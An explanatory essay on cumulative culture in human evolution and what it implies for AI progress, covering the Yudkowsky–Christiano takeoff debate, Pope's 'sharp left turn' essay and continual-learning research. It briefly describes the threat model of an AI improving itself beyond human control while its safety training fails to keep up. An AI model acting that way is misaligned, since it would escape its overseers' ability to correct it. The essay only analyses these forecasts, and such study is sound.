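4. Agents survive or die. Larger brains raise the risk of death, and knowledge lowers it.

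The risk of death for an agent with brain size b and knowledge a is:

risk = (b²/10,000) × exp(−λa/b)

Here λ measures how much knowledge helps an animal survive in its environment. When λ is 2, an agent with a brain of size 50 has a 25% risk of dying if it knows nothing, 9% if its brain is half full of knowledge and 3% if its brain is full. A large brain is therefore not worth having unless there is enough knowledge to fill it.

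An agent that learns alone acquires, on average, a fixed fraction of what its brain can hold, while an agent that copies acquires a fixed fraction of what its teacher knows. Suppose a brain can hold 40 units of knowledge, an agent can fill half of it alone, and copying preserves 90% of a teacher's knowledge. A child who learns alone gets 20 units. Copying a parent who also learned alone yields only 18, but copying an adult who knows 30 yields 27. So copying is better than learning alone once there are knowledgeable adults to copy. Until then, it is better only if it is almost perfect.

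If copying becomes established, several changes reinforce one another. Knowledge lets a group find more food and grow larger. A larger group has more adults worth copying, so agents that copy well learn more, and the benefits of larger brains come to outweigh their drawbacks. A longer youth also becomes an advantage because there is more to learn. *The origins of human cumulative culture* likewise treats advanced human thinking as a result of selection for culture rather than the original cause of culture.

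Muthukrishna and colleagues ran each simulation for 200,000 generations, or roughly the time since human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They counted a culture as cumulative if an average agent had less than a 0.1% chance of learning the group's average knowledge alone. This happened only in a narrow range of conditions:

- Copying had to be very accurate. When the simulation began with individual learners, copying had to preserve nearly 100% of a teacher's knowledge. When it began with social learners, about 85% was enough.
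- Individual learning had to be good enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless.
- Knowledge had to improve survival substantially.
- The best-informed agents could have only slightly more offspring than the rest. Otherwise large-brained individual learners took over before copying could spread, and these populations often died out.

These conditions are narrow, which could explain why many animals copy one another but only humans have built up complex technology. The exact accuracy threshold is less informative, because Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately put copying at a disadvantage. Agents that relied on copying could miss the second chance to learn, and accuracy could not evolve.

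Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.42 among the other simulated species. In real primates it is between 0.48 and 0.61. This gives the cultural explanation some support but doesn't settle the question, since other theories also predict larger brains in larger groups. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the cultural explanation is compatible with many of those theories, because almost any demanding skill that animals learn from one another could drive the process. This flexibility also makes the cultural explanation harder to test.

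The model doesn't favour learning from others over thinking. It assumes that a larger brain improves individual learning, even if the brain grew because of copying. In the model, cumulative culture begins only among capable individual learners. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) also starts from an ape ancestor that was already highly intelligent.

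### When copying beats improving

The simulation treats knowledge as a single quantity, so it cannot show when someone should stop copying a particular technique and try to improve it. Miu, Rendell and colleagues studied this choice in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) by running a computer tournament. Entrants competing for €25,000 submitted a total of 51 strategies for simulated agents.

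Agents lived for an average of 50 rounds. In each round, an agent could use or refine a behaviour it knew, discover a new one, or copy one from another agent. Agents earned points only by using behaviours, and those with more points per round had more offspring. About ten refinements could make a behaviour more valuable than the best unrefined one.

Everyone did better in populations where agents had refined their behaviour, but refining usually did not benefit the agent that did it. For example, an agent that gives up a round worth 20 points to make a behaviour worth one point more needs 20 further rounds to make up the loss. Another agent can later copy the improved behaviour and get the extra point without doing the refining. Miu and colleagues call this the refinement paradox.

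The average penalty for refining was small, and in the first stage of the tournament it was less than twice its standard error. The timing of refinement seems to have mattered more than its frequency. The top four strategies all refined only in particular circumstances. The winner estimated how refined the population's behaviour already was and stopped refining when the level was high.

Miu and colleagues then compared successful refiners with a much simpler strategy of copying one behaviour at random and using it for life. The simple strategy did worse when behaviour was still crude, but it could take over when behaviour was already highly refined, because almost anything an agent copied was good.

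This might explain an odd result that Boyd and colleagues describe from puzzle-box experiments. After watching an adult open a box, children copy even the visibly unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. The chimpanzees are more efficient at that task, but a child surrounded by tools that took generations to develop is usually right to assume that each step has a purpose.

Blind copying did well in the tournament partly because refinement had a maximum level, which populations reached in 60% of the simulations where agents could refine. Agents also could not combine two behaviours into a third, or reward someone for an improvement. If people can always make a technology better, a population of blind copiers may succeed for a while but will make no further progress.

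### From watching to explaining

Accurate copying is easier with a helpful teacher. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, tried to reconstruct how teaching changed over 3.3 million years. They took 103 practices, from stone hammers to number symbols, and judged the simplest kind of teaching that would have been enough to pass each one on. They used experiments, studies of recent peoples and the opinions of other specialists. They found these broad changes:

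| Period | How learners were most likely to pick up new practices |
|---|---|
| 3.3–2 million years ago | Watching closely, many times |
| 2 million–400,000 years ago | Watching someone who slowed down or exaggerated the actions to help |
| From 400,000–300,000 years ago | Hearing or seeing an explanation along with the actions |
| After about 75,000 years ago | Learning separate skills and combining them, sometimes from explanation alone |

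Gestures with some words might have been enough for an explanation, without full spoken language. Colagè and d'Errico found no abrupt change at any point, which they consider incompatible with the idea that modern thinking originated in a single biological change.

The sequence held up when they varied the dates, but it depends on their judgements about what each practice required. They inferred the teaching from the practice, so complicated tools almost automatically imply complicated teaching, and the reconstruction cannot show whether better teaching made better tools possible or the other way round. It also provides little evidence about reasoning, since someone who can follow an explanation of how to haft a spear must also understand something about spears.

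### Learning how to think

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn some distinctively human ways of thinking from one another. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved a special ability to read, yet learning to read changes how the brain works. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking develop in a similar way. On this view, babies inherit a sociable temperament, a tendency to pay attention to people and a powerful general ability to learn, and they acquire the rest through culture.

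*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a related approach. If a species started with minds much like a chimpanzee's, small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention would let its young learn more from others. Each generation could then build a richer learning environment for the next.

The chimpanzees that copied better after growing up with people support Heyes on imitation. But upbringing has limits, since no ape raised by people has learned to speak or reason like a human adult. Language is harder for Heyes to explain because, as Pinker notes, people can develop one without a long-established community to learn it from. Deaf children who came together at new schools in Nicaragua from the late 1970s created their own sign language. But those who learned it early on, when it had few signs for thoughts and beliefs,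 were worse than later learners at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, and they improved after picking up more of these signs. The children seem to have arrived with a strong ability to create language, but to have gained part of their ability to understand other minds from the language itself.

If Heyes is even partly right, comparing adult humans with adult apes cannot separate thinking from learning, because an adult human's reasoning already includes methods that other people invented. A child who has learned to count can work out sums that nobody has shown her, but an equally clever child in a society without number words could not. Researchers cannot raise a child without other people to find out how well a human would think alone. They can still separate thinking from learning over shorter periods, by giving people of similar ability different things to copy, or people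 of different ability the same things.

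## Does the small biological gap between apes and humans imply a sudden jump in AI?

Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and their brains still have much the same parts. Yet only humans have walked on the Moon. If a modest change in the brain made this difference, a modest change in an AI system might also have enormous effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, made the best-known argument of this kind. Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff, made the best-known reply.

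### From apes to AI

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who know the history of the universe but have never seen intelligence. The Believer predicts that early humans will one day design complex machines far faster than evolution can. The Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this, and that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. When a reader asked whether this was only a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was. He meant it to show how absurd a correct prediction can sound.

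Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, developed the comparison into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors blindly, by keeping whatever random changes happened to help.
2. The improvements did not get much harder to find. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*.
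3. The later improvements still had very large effects, and there is no known reason for progress to become harder just above the human level.
4. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should find each step easier than evolution did.
5. An AI that improves AI can use each gain to find the next one, so it should progress much faster than evolution, unless it is too weak to get started.

Given the fourth step, Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers who had needed 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* then needed another 90 to reach the human level. Nearly all of the evolution that produced humans had already happened by the time of *Homo erectus*.

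For the fifth step, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, as an analogy. Each neutron in a reactor can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number that result from one neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. In Chicago k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. He thinks an AI's attempts to improve itself may have a similar threshold, with little happening below it and very fast growth above it.

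The second step is the hardest to check, because nobody can measure from fossils how much thinking improved. One of Yudkowsky's two indirect tests is to compare humans with other species. If progress had become much harder, he argues, other species should have had time to nearly catch up with us, as poisonous species have with one another. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, but humans are the only species with language.

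His other test uses population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearers a fraction s more offspring than average, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance is 0.6% and the spread takes about 8,750 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, evolution would almost have stopped.

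This sets a minimum for the advantage in offspring, but not for the improvement in thinking. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a small improvement in thinking could bring a large advantage in offspring, for example if everyone prefers the slightly cleverer mate. Culture could have a similar effect. In the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, larger brains became more worthwhile as knowledge built up. Evolution could then have kept improving brains at a steady pace even if each change improved thinking less than the one before.

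Selection effects might also make a very unlikely step in evolution look easy in hindsight, because people can study evolution only on a planet where it produced people. Yudkowsky replies that on such a planet the very unlikely steps should be spread over its whole history, so the few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are probably too short to contain one.

### Bigger brains, faster brains or more brains

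Yudkowsky attributes most of the human advantage to better algorithms, meaning the ways a brain processes information. He compares this explanation with three others.

The first is size. Schoenemann, who studies brain evolution, describes skulls from more than 150 individuals, which show that brain volume roughly tripled over three million years. Human brains are now about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. But selection can change an organ's size quickly, so Yudkowsky thinks evolution would have needed much less time if size had been enough. Neanderthals also had large brains, and Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy* calls it a mystery that they seemingly achieved less.

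The growth in brain size is still evidence about algorithms. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a mutation that let a smaller brain do the same work would have led brains to shrink if extra thinking had been of little use. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms seem to have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting. A fourfold increase in size was enough to reach human intelligence, which counts against theories in which each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

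A neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so a person can take at most about 100 sequential mental steps per second, while a processor can take billions. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' fatigue limits their work more than equipment does. But astronomers already use every available minute on the big telescopes, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. He doubts that faster hardware will be a main cause of rapid progress in AI.

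Yudkowsky's example for population is a 1999 chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and more than 50,000 people on the internet, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their abilities inefficiently, because they cannot copy a skill from one brain to another. However, Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the other side's online discussions. The crowd also played far better than its best members could have alone, so the game is at least as good an example of what a group can add.

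Of the three, population is the most awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. He says that the more we credit large populations or writing for a technology such as nuclear weapons, the less we can credit better brains. He accepts that humans may have gained a great deal from the ability to accumulate knowledge, and that this may be a one-time gain. But because people have to explain everything in words, he doubts that they have already had most of it.

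### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replied in 2018 that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution did not select for that ability. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in their own surroundings, which took very little science. It also acted mainly on individuals, and a chimpanzee that taught others something useful might have gained little for itself. So it would not be surprising if a simple change could have made chimpanzees much better at building up knowledge.

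Christiano thinks human technology rose abruptly because it depended on abilities that evolution began to favour only late. Similarly, a sprinter who takes up the long jump at 25 might reach in one season a distance that took other jumpers ten years. Her jump distance would rise suddenly, but her strength and speed would not.

AI developers want useful systems from the start, so if a general ability makes a system more useful, they have a reason to build it in early, even in a crude form. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should then already be doing valuable work. Christiano therefore expects a series of weaker systems, each with large effects, before any system that could transform the world.

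This reply challenges the suddenness of the change, not the claim that better thinking kept bringing gains. Christiano expects very fast progress too. In one of his examples of continuous progress, AI doubles the pace of AI research after a year, then again after six months, then after three. If that pattern continued, all later doublings would happen within two years of the start. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

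Brain tissue takes a lot of energy and matures slowly, and big heads make birth difficult. Schoenemann concludes that brains could not have grown so much unless the growth was adaptive. For two or three million years, then, selection must have favoured something that large brains do. That period is late in the history of animals, but it covers most of the time since *Australopithecus*.

Evolution may not have been selecting for technology. Paige and Perreault found that toolmaking stayed close to what a beginner could manage until about 600,000 years ago, when brains had already been growing for well over a million years. People may have needed the extra capacity to find food or to live in larger groups. This supports Christiano's account of what evolution was selecting for, but it is less reassuring about sudden change, because a capacity that grew for one purpose later turned out to serve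 another, and technology then began to advance much faster.

### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section, and the two then argued for several hours in an online chat. Yudkowsky mainly objected that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and then looked for reasons to set aside the human case. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of what goes into a human brain but far less than 10% of the effect humans have on the world. Evolution shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and the same brains later designed nuclear reactors. So in at least one kind of mind, a small change opens up many abilities at once, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

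Christiano argued that even if such minds are possible, somebody would build a worse one first. If one system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, a system from some years earlier could probably have done it in a month, and would have done it first.

Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next round. Nearly identical reactor designs can have k just below 1 or just above it. After 10,000 rounds, a k of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while a k of 1.001 multiplies the starting number by about 22,000. By analogy, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is very good at it.

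The reactor is a better model for an AI working alone than for a company that uses AI. Human researchers were improving AI before AI could help, so progress continues even while AI contributes little, and AI's growing contribution adds to it. Christiano therefore expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the point when it worked as fast as they did, and saw no reason for it to be thousands of times faster by then. Yudkowsky's threshold would matter more if a system could make improvements that people could not make however fast they worked, or if its developers had held back from using it in research.

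They also disagreed about precedents. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a break from earlier progress. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes on a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected them to be much rarer once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars or more on the technology.

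The two then tried to find something to bet on, and mostly failed. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to start at under $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if most programmers adopted it within two. He also thought regulation would keep early AI from changing the economy much, so world output might stay on its usual path until the very end. Christiano predicted steady improvement in AI products, but Yudkowsky had not ruled it out, so such improvement is only weak evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's.

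### Could a simple change have given chimpanzees culture?

Yudkowsky could take a yes to mean that small changes to a mind can have huge effects, and Christiano could take it to mean that evolution missed an easy improvement because it was not selecting for it. Deciding between them requires knowing why chimpanzees never got the change, and there are at least three possible reasons.

Culture may be nearly useless until copying is good enough. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average with the tenth learner, compared with the twentieth at 95% and the hundredth at 99%. Each further improvement in copying therefore helps more than the last. The simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues also had such a threshold. If this explains the jump from apes to humans, the jump comes from the nature of the ability itself, and AI developers who aimed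 directly at that ability might see a jump too.

A second possibility is that culture would have helped chimpanzees as a group but not the individuals who started it. A call that means "snake" doesn't help the first animal to make it if no others understand it. Listeners also need some reason to trust the speaker. This explanation best fits Christiano's argument, since a company can build both the speaker and the listener. But other animals do help one another, especially their relatives, so language could have begun within families.

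The third is that culture needed several complicated abilities that chimpanzees lacked, such as a child's talent for picking up grammar. In that case no simple change would have been enough. Progress could still look sudden, because the last missing ability would make all the others more useful.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one of these. Chimpanzees that grew up with people became better at copying, but none went on to build up knowledge with other chimpanzees. A decisive experiment would be to breed monkeys for thousands of generations, choosing those that came closest to having a technological culture, and see whether they improved steadily, as Christiano's view implies they would.

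AI developers could miss something simple, just as evolution may have. Many AI researchers lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in 1969, but today's leading systems are neural networks. While researchers neglect a good idea, computers keep getting cheaper. This can create an overhang, which is unused computing capacity that produces a rapid gain once somebody tries the idea.

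Developers also don't choose every ability directly. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to predict the next word in a text, and it also learned to translate and answer questions. In this way training resembles natural selection, which rewards one thing and produces others as by-products. But after training, developers test the model and decide what to change in the next one, which natural selection can't do. Christiano's reply is therefore more convincing for abilities that developers can measure than for those they don't yet know to look for.

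### Fast by which clock?

Human evolution was fast or slow depending on the comparison. Scientific American cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that the brain grew by about a tablespoonful every 100,000 years from two million to 250,000 years ago, which was too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice.

Converting this into a forecast gives very different answers depending on where we start counting. Animals have existed in great variety for about 550 million years, and the last five million, in which human brains evolved, are about 0.9% of that. The same share of the 70 years since AI research began is about eight months. But if the important change was everything since the start of farming, 10,000 years ago, the same calculation gives 11 hours. Biology gives us no reason to prefer either starting point, or to think that a share of elapsed time should carry over to AI at all.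 The human case can at most suggest that AI might change quickly compared with its own past, but we can't use it to estimate how many months that would take.

The measure of success is just as uncertain. When the Upper Palaeolithic began in Europe, the people there were few and scattered. Judged by their effect on the world, they would not have ranked far ahead of other large predators. Their descendants, with much the same brains, built cities and rockets. If we measure intelligence by success, then it rose enormously while brains hardly changed.

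So the Moon landing is a poor measure of how much evolution gained by improving the brain. Tests of individuals would be better, but young children did no better than chimpanzees on Herrmann and colleagues' physical tasks, and adults have had years of instruction from other people. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that AI is in a stronger position than those Europeans' descendants, who could use what they learned to make better tools but not to redesign their own brains. That is a reason to expect fast progress in AI, but it depends on what software can do and doesn't rely on the comparison between apes and humans.

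### When the comparison would hold

Whether humans succeeded through individual intelligence or accumulated culture doesn't settle how AI will develop. If individual intelligence explains all of human success, AI could still improve gradually because developers release many intermediate versions, or slowly because research has to wait for experiments. If culture explains all of it, one AI system might still hold knowledge that people had to divide among thousands. People needed culture partly because the birth canal limits skull size and because their knowledge is lost when they die, but developers can make a model larger without either problem. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope entirely rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI.

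The comparison supports a sudden jump only if AI shares certain features of the human case. Some ability would have to make many others more useful, and AI systems would have to lack it while already having everything else they needed. Developers would also have to overlook this ability or be unable to build a weak version worth having. Researchers can look for evidence of these conditions directly in AI systems, for example by checking whether a small design change improves performance on many unrelated tasks at once.

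For a jump to leave one developer far ahead of all the others, the others must also be unable to copy it. In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, one reader pointed out that chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind a better human brain, so those genes could spread only as humans themselves spread. People can copy a neighbour's invention, which has limited how far any one group could get ahead. Yudkowsky answered that a human could not simply install an AI's improved way of thinking. But a rival AI might be able to, if the two systems were similar enough and the first system's developer had not kept the method secret.

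## If culture made humans powerful, does AI have a similar jump ahead?

Forecasters who think culture explains most of the difference between people and other apes disagree about what this implies for AI. Some think AI systems already have the advantage that culture gave people, so no similar jump lies ahead. Others think AI systems have so far mostly drawn on human culture, and that progress will accelerate sharply once they can build on their own discoveries.

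### A gain that happened once

Pope argued against expecting another jump in an April 2023 essay that won first prize in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. Pope was responding to warnings of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields and its safety training fails to keep up.

The argument starts from learning being much faster than evolution. An animal learns all its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies, and natural selection changes the next generation's genes only slightly. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, their knowledge would build up about 100,000 times as fast as their genes improved.

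The figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to compare an adjustment in a brain with a round of natural selection, and children spend much of their time learning things their parents already know. But Pope's main point needs only a large difference. Evolution had left an enormous overhang, because brains had been learning quickly for hundreds of millions of years before culture let the results accumulate.

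Pope sees no comparable overhang in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than millions of small ones that they soon delete, and the trained model keeps what it learned. They start each new model from scratch, but this wastes little because each one uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, perfectly reusing the work of all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the computing power behind the newest.

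Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI could speed up AI research or AI systems could gather and improve their own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and thinks we should predict it from what we know about AI, not from human evolution. Critics reply that AI systems improving their own training data looks a lot like culture, since parents and teachers also choose and improve what the next generation learns from.

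### Why only humans?

Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young apes learn from their mothers, and some neurons in a monkey's brain respond both when it performs an action and when it sees another monkey do the same. If passing on more knowledge would have been so valuable, it is odd that the ability to do so took so long to evolve.

Pope argues that other animals can pass on only a limited amount of knowledge, and already do so. A mother who teaches her young to find food gives every generation the same head start, so the species keeps a constant advantage over what its genes alone would provide. In humans, the head start grows with each generation.

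This describes what is special about people without explaining it. People may have been able to pass on more knowledge than other apes. Or they may have invented something, such as symbolic language, that let them get more out of abilities other apes also had, much as a modem gets more out of an old telephone line. If an invention made the difference, AI systems could have plenty of capacity for passing on knowledge and still lack an invention that would let them use it well. A jump would then be more likely than Pope thinks.

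Pope concludes that the human jump is not evidence that AI will make a similar one. An observation supports a theory only if it would have been less likely if the theory were false. If the waste in evolution was bound to produce a jump once culture appeared, the jump would have happened whether or not intelligent systems generally tend to make jumps.

The logic is sound, but it requires confidence in the explanation. Suppose the explanation has an even chance of being right, and that if it is wrong and there is no general tendency to jump, humans had only a 20% chance of jumping. The overall chance of a human jump without a general tendency is then 60%, compared with near certainty if there is one. Someone who thought a general tendency was 50% likely before considering human history should raise that to about 63%. With these numbers, human history is still weak evidence for a jump in AI.

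### Farming and industry

Human progress accelerated again after people began farming, and again with industry, though their brains had hardly changed. If culture released a single overhang, it is not obvious why there were further accelerations.

Pope's account can explain some of this. Writing and printing let people pass on more of what they had learned, so the original overhang may have taken thousands of years to use up. AI systems already benefit from both inventions. But farming fed larger populations, which could support more specialists, and scientists developed better ways to test which ideas were true. These changes increased how much new knowledge people produced, not just how much they preserved, and AI developers might find similar improvements.

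The later accelerations are therefore a good reason to doubt that passing on knowledge brings only one large gain, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden gain, because farming took thousands of years to spread across the world and industry took generations to transform even the countries where it began.

### Slow by a cultural clock

Another argument for gradual progress in AI, made in 2019, is based on the slow growth of human power. If people became powerful because a small change in their brains let them invent things, a small change might do the same for AI. But if they became powerful because they were good at absorbing culture, most of that power took tens of thousands of years to build up. On this argument, the only sharp change was gaining the ability to absorb some culture, and AI had already gained it by 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 could write passable prose after training on web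 pages.

Human culture grew slowly partly because people take decades to grow up and teach their successors. About 400 generations have lived since farming began. For AI systems, 400 rounds of learning from their predecessors would take 200 years at one round every six months, or 13 months at one round a day. These figures aren't forecasts, because we don't know whether a round would add as much knowledge as a human generation did. But AI wouldn't necessarily need as long as humans did to make a similar jump.

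The argument also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that gradual improvement in absorbing culture produces gradual improvement in results. A student who understands slightly more of each book also chooses better books, and may end up far ahead of a classmate who began only a little behind. GPT-2 was far from capturing most of the meaning in its training text, and a model that captured much more of it could have been much more useful.

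### A threshold for learning from others

Also in 2019, the cultural account led to the opposite forecast, that AI progress will become very fast once systems know enough to learn from one another. In simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, copying usually helped only after some agents had learned enough on their own to be worth copying. Brains, groups and knowledge then grew together. Applied to AI, this suggests that developers are still working on the first stage, individual learning.

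How much warning we would have of such a jump depends on where social learning comes from. If it is a separate ability, developers would have to invent it, and others could see them working on it. But Heyes thinks people build it out of general abilities such as attention and memory. If AI systems could do the same, social learning might appear as a by-product of ordinary improvements.

Language models do not fit this forecast well, because they acquired the two kinds of learning in the opposite order. Developers first trained them to imitate human writing, and only later trained them extensively by trial and error. The models had plenty to copy from the start, so they did not need clever individuals to produce it first. The threshold that matters for AI may therefore be the ability to add reliably to what was copied.

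Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, makes a similar point in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He divides progress into generating and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. He thinks Pope covers only the sharing. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense.

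AlphaZero also improved without new data, but the rules of the game determined who had won. Software that checks proofs can provide similar feedback in mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for running a business or choosing a military strategy, so a system has to rely on its own judgement or wait for results. Pope agrees that a system can teach itself only where it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. Byrnes adds that people's judgement itself improves with practice, even when nobody tells them the right answer.

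When OpenAI's o1 was among the leading models, Byrnes thought that publicly available systems did little selecting or building of this kind. A system that noticed a mistake could remember the correction only within its context window, the text it can take in at one time, unless developers included it in later training. Scientists, by contrast, can remove a discredited idea from textbooks so that the next generation doesn't learn it.

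### What language models inherited

A new language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Children need years to learn a small part of what earlier generations wrote down, and have to choose which part. A model can also combine knowledge of medicine, law and programming without the need to bring together three specialists who understand one another. If written knowledge were all that mattered, AI would already have received most of the benefit of human culture.

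But a written description often leaves out what a beginner most needs. The Polar Inuit, for example, could not rebuild their kayaks from memory. Laboratory scientists and mechanics also learn a lot by watching and handling things that they may never write down. A model may be able to describe the published method for an experiment but not what an experienced technician does when the experiment starts to go wrong.

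*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) includes the same concern among its 23 proposed requirements for general intelligence. People form concepts partly by seeing and handling the things that words refer to, while a language model's words may be connected only to other words. Bakshi concludes that no single improvement in design can produce general intelligence. Missing practical skills don't support a claim that strong, because developers can also train models on images, the results of running code, or data from robots. Experiments are needed to show how much this would help.

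The written record also contains mistakes, and a model trained on the web learns from discredited textbooks as well as corrected ones. There could therefore be an overhang in the text itself, because a model with better judgement might get much more out of it, for instance by finding a result in old data that nobody had analysed properly. Byrnes says this happens all the time in his neuroscience research. But developers can use each model to filter or rewrite the training text for the next, and if they do so as soon as it helps, the benefits should be spread over several models.

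### Learning on the job

An office worker who learns on Monday that a customer's files use an unusual date format will still know it on Tuesday, but an AI agent often won't unless someone has arranged for it to save the information. Researchers call the ability to keep improving like this continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes two places where an agent can store what it learns. One is the model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training. The other is a record outside the model, such as a file of notes, which software puts back into the context window when the agent needs it.

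*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that most current research concentrates on the context window. Notes are easy to inspect and delete, while training on new material can make a model worse at things it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Notes can help an AI agent improve without any change to its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that recorded whether its work succeeded and any corrections it later received. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had previously failed, though most remained unsolved.

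A harder test, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), gave worse results. It measured how much leading models improve over a series of related tasks, separately from what they could already do. The tasks come from six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. Within each field, they share a hidden pattern, such as the layout of a program or an opponent's strategy, which an agent can discover only by remembering earlier tasks. Agents often read too much into the latest result or failed to apply what they had found. Systems with purpose-built memories did worse than those that simply kept the earlier tasks in the context window.

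This is a bad sign for existing memory systems, because the simple method stops working when the context window fills up. A summary takes less space, but the agent has to decide what to leave out before it knows what it will need. Agents can also retrieve notes for tasks they don't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that keeps all its notes in one shared memory, so it gets a rule it learned for one kind of bug while working on another kind.

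*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar failure. Epoch had AI systems repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers, and by July had found little evidence that they learned from experience. Developers have since released stronger models, and agents are learning faster within long runs. In tests lasting up to 72 hours, the speed at which new models learned from their environment doubled about every three months among those released after September 2025. But agents may still lose what they learned when a run ends.

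As late as October, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) said that agents could not reliably improve from experience over long deployments. It proposes that agents learn how to manage their notes as well as what to write in them, without any change to the model. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) favours combining notes with changes to the model, after finding that further training on tasks with checkable answers can improve how agents use what they have saved.

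Rich Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in AI, is more optimistic about changing the weights. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. The two have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a commercial interest in this being true. They may be right, but an agent that didn't forget would still have to work out which of its experiences contained a lesson.

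### Would lasting learning release an overhang?

Pope's claim that AI keeps what it learns is true of training, but often not of what a model learns while in use. An agent may spend hours working out how a company's software fits together, then lose what it learned when the session ends. The animals in Pope's argument similarly lose what they learned when they die. If many agents are working at once, a lot of useful experience could be lost.

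The waste is smaller than it was before human culture, though, because developers can already save records of an agent's work, where customers and the law allow it, and use them to train the next model. Suppose a lesson now takes six months to reach other agents. A system that learned continuously might pass it on within a day, about 180 times as fast. But agents would not discover 180 times as many lessons, so progress would speed up by much less.

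Many agents would also learn the same lessons. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common lessons, and each agent learns one at random. Together, 1,000 agents would learn about 632 different lessons, and 10,000 agents would learn practically all of them. After that, more experience of the same kind would add almost nothing. Progress would continue only if those lessons let agents attempt harder work, from which they could learn something new.

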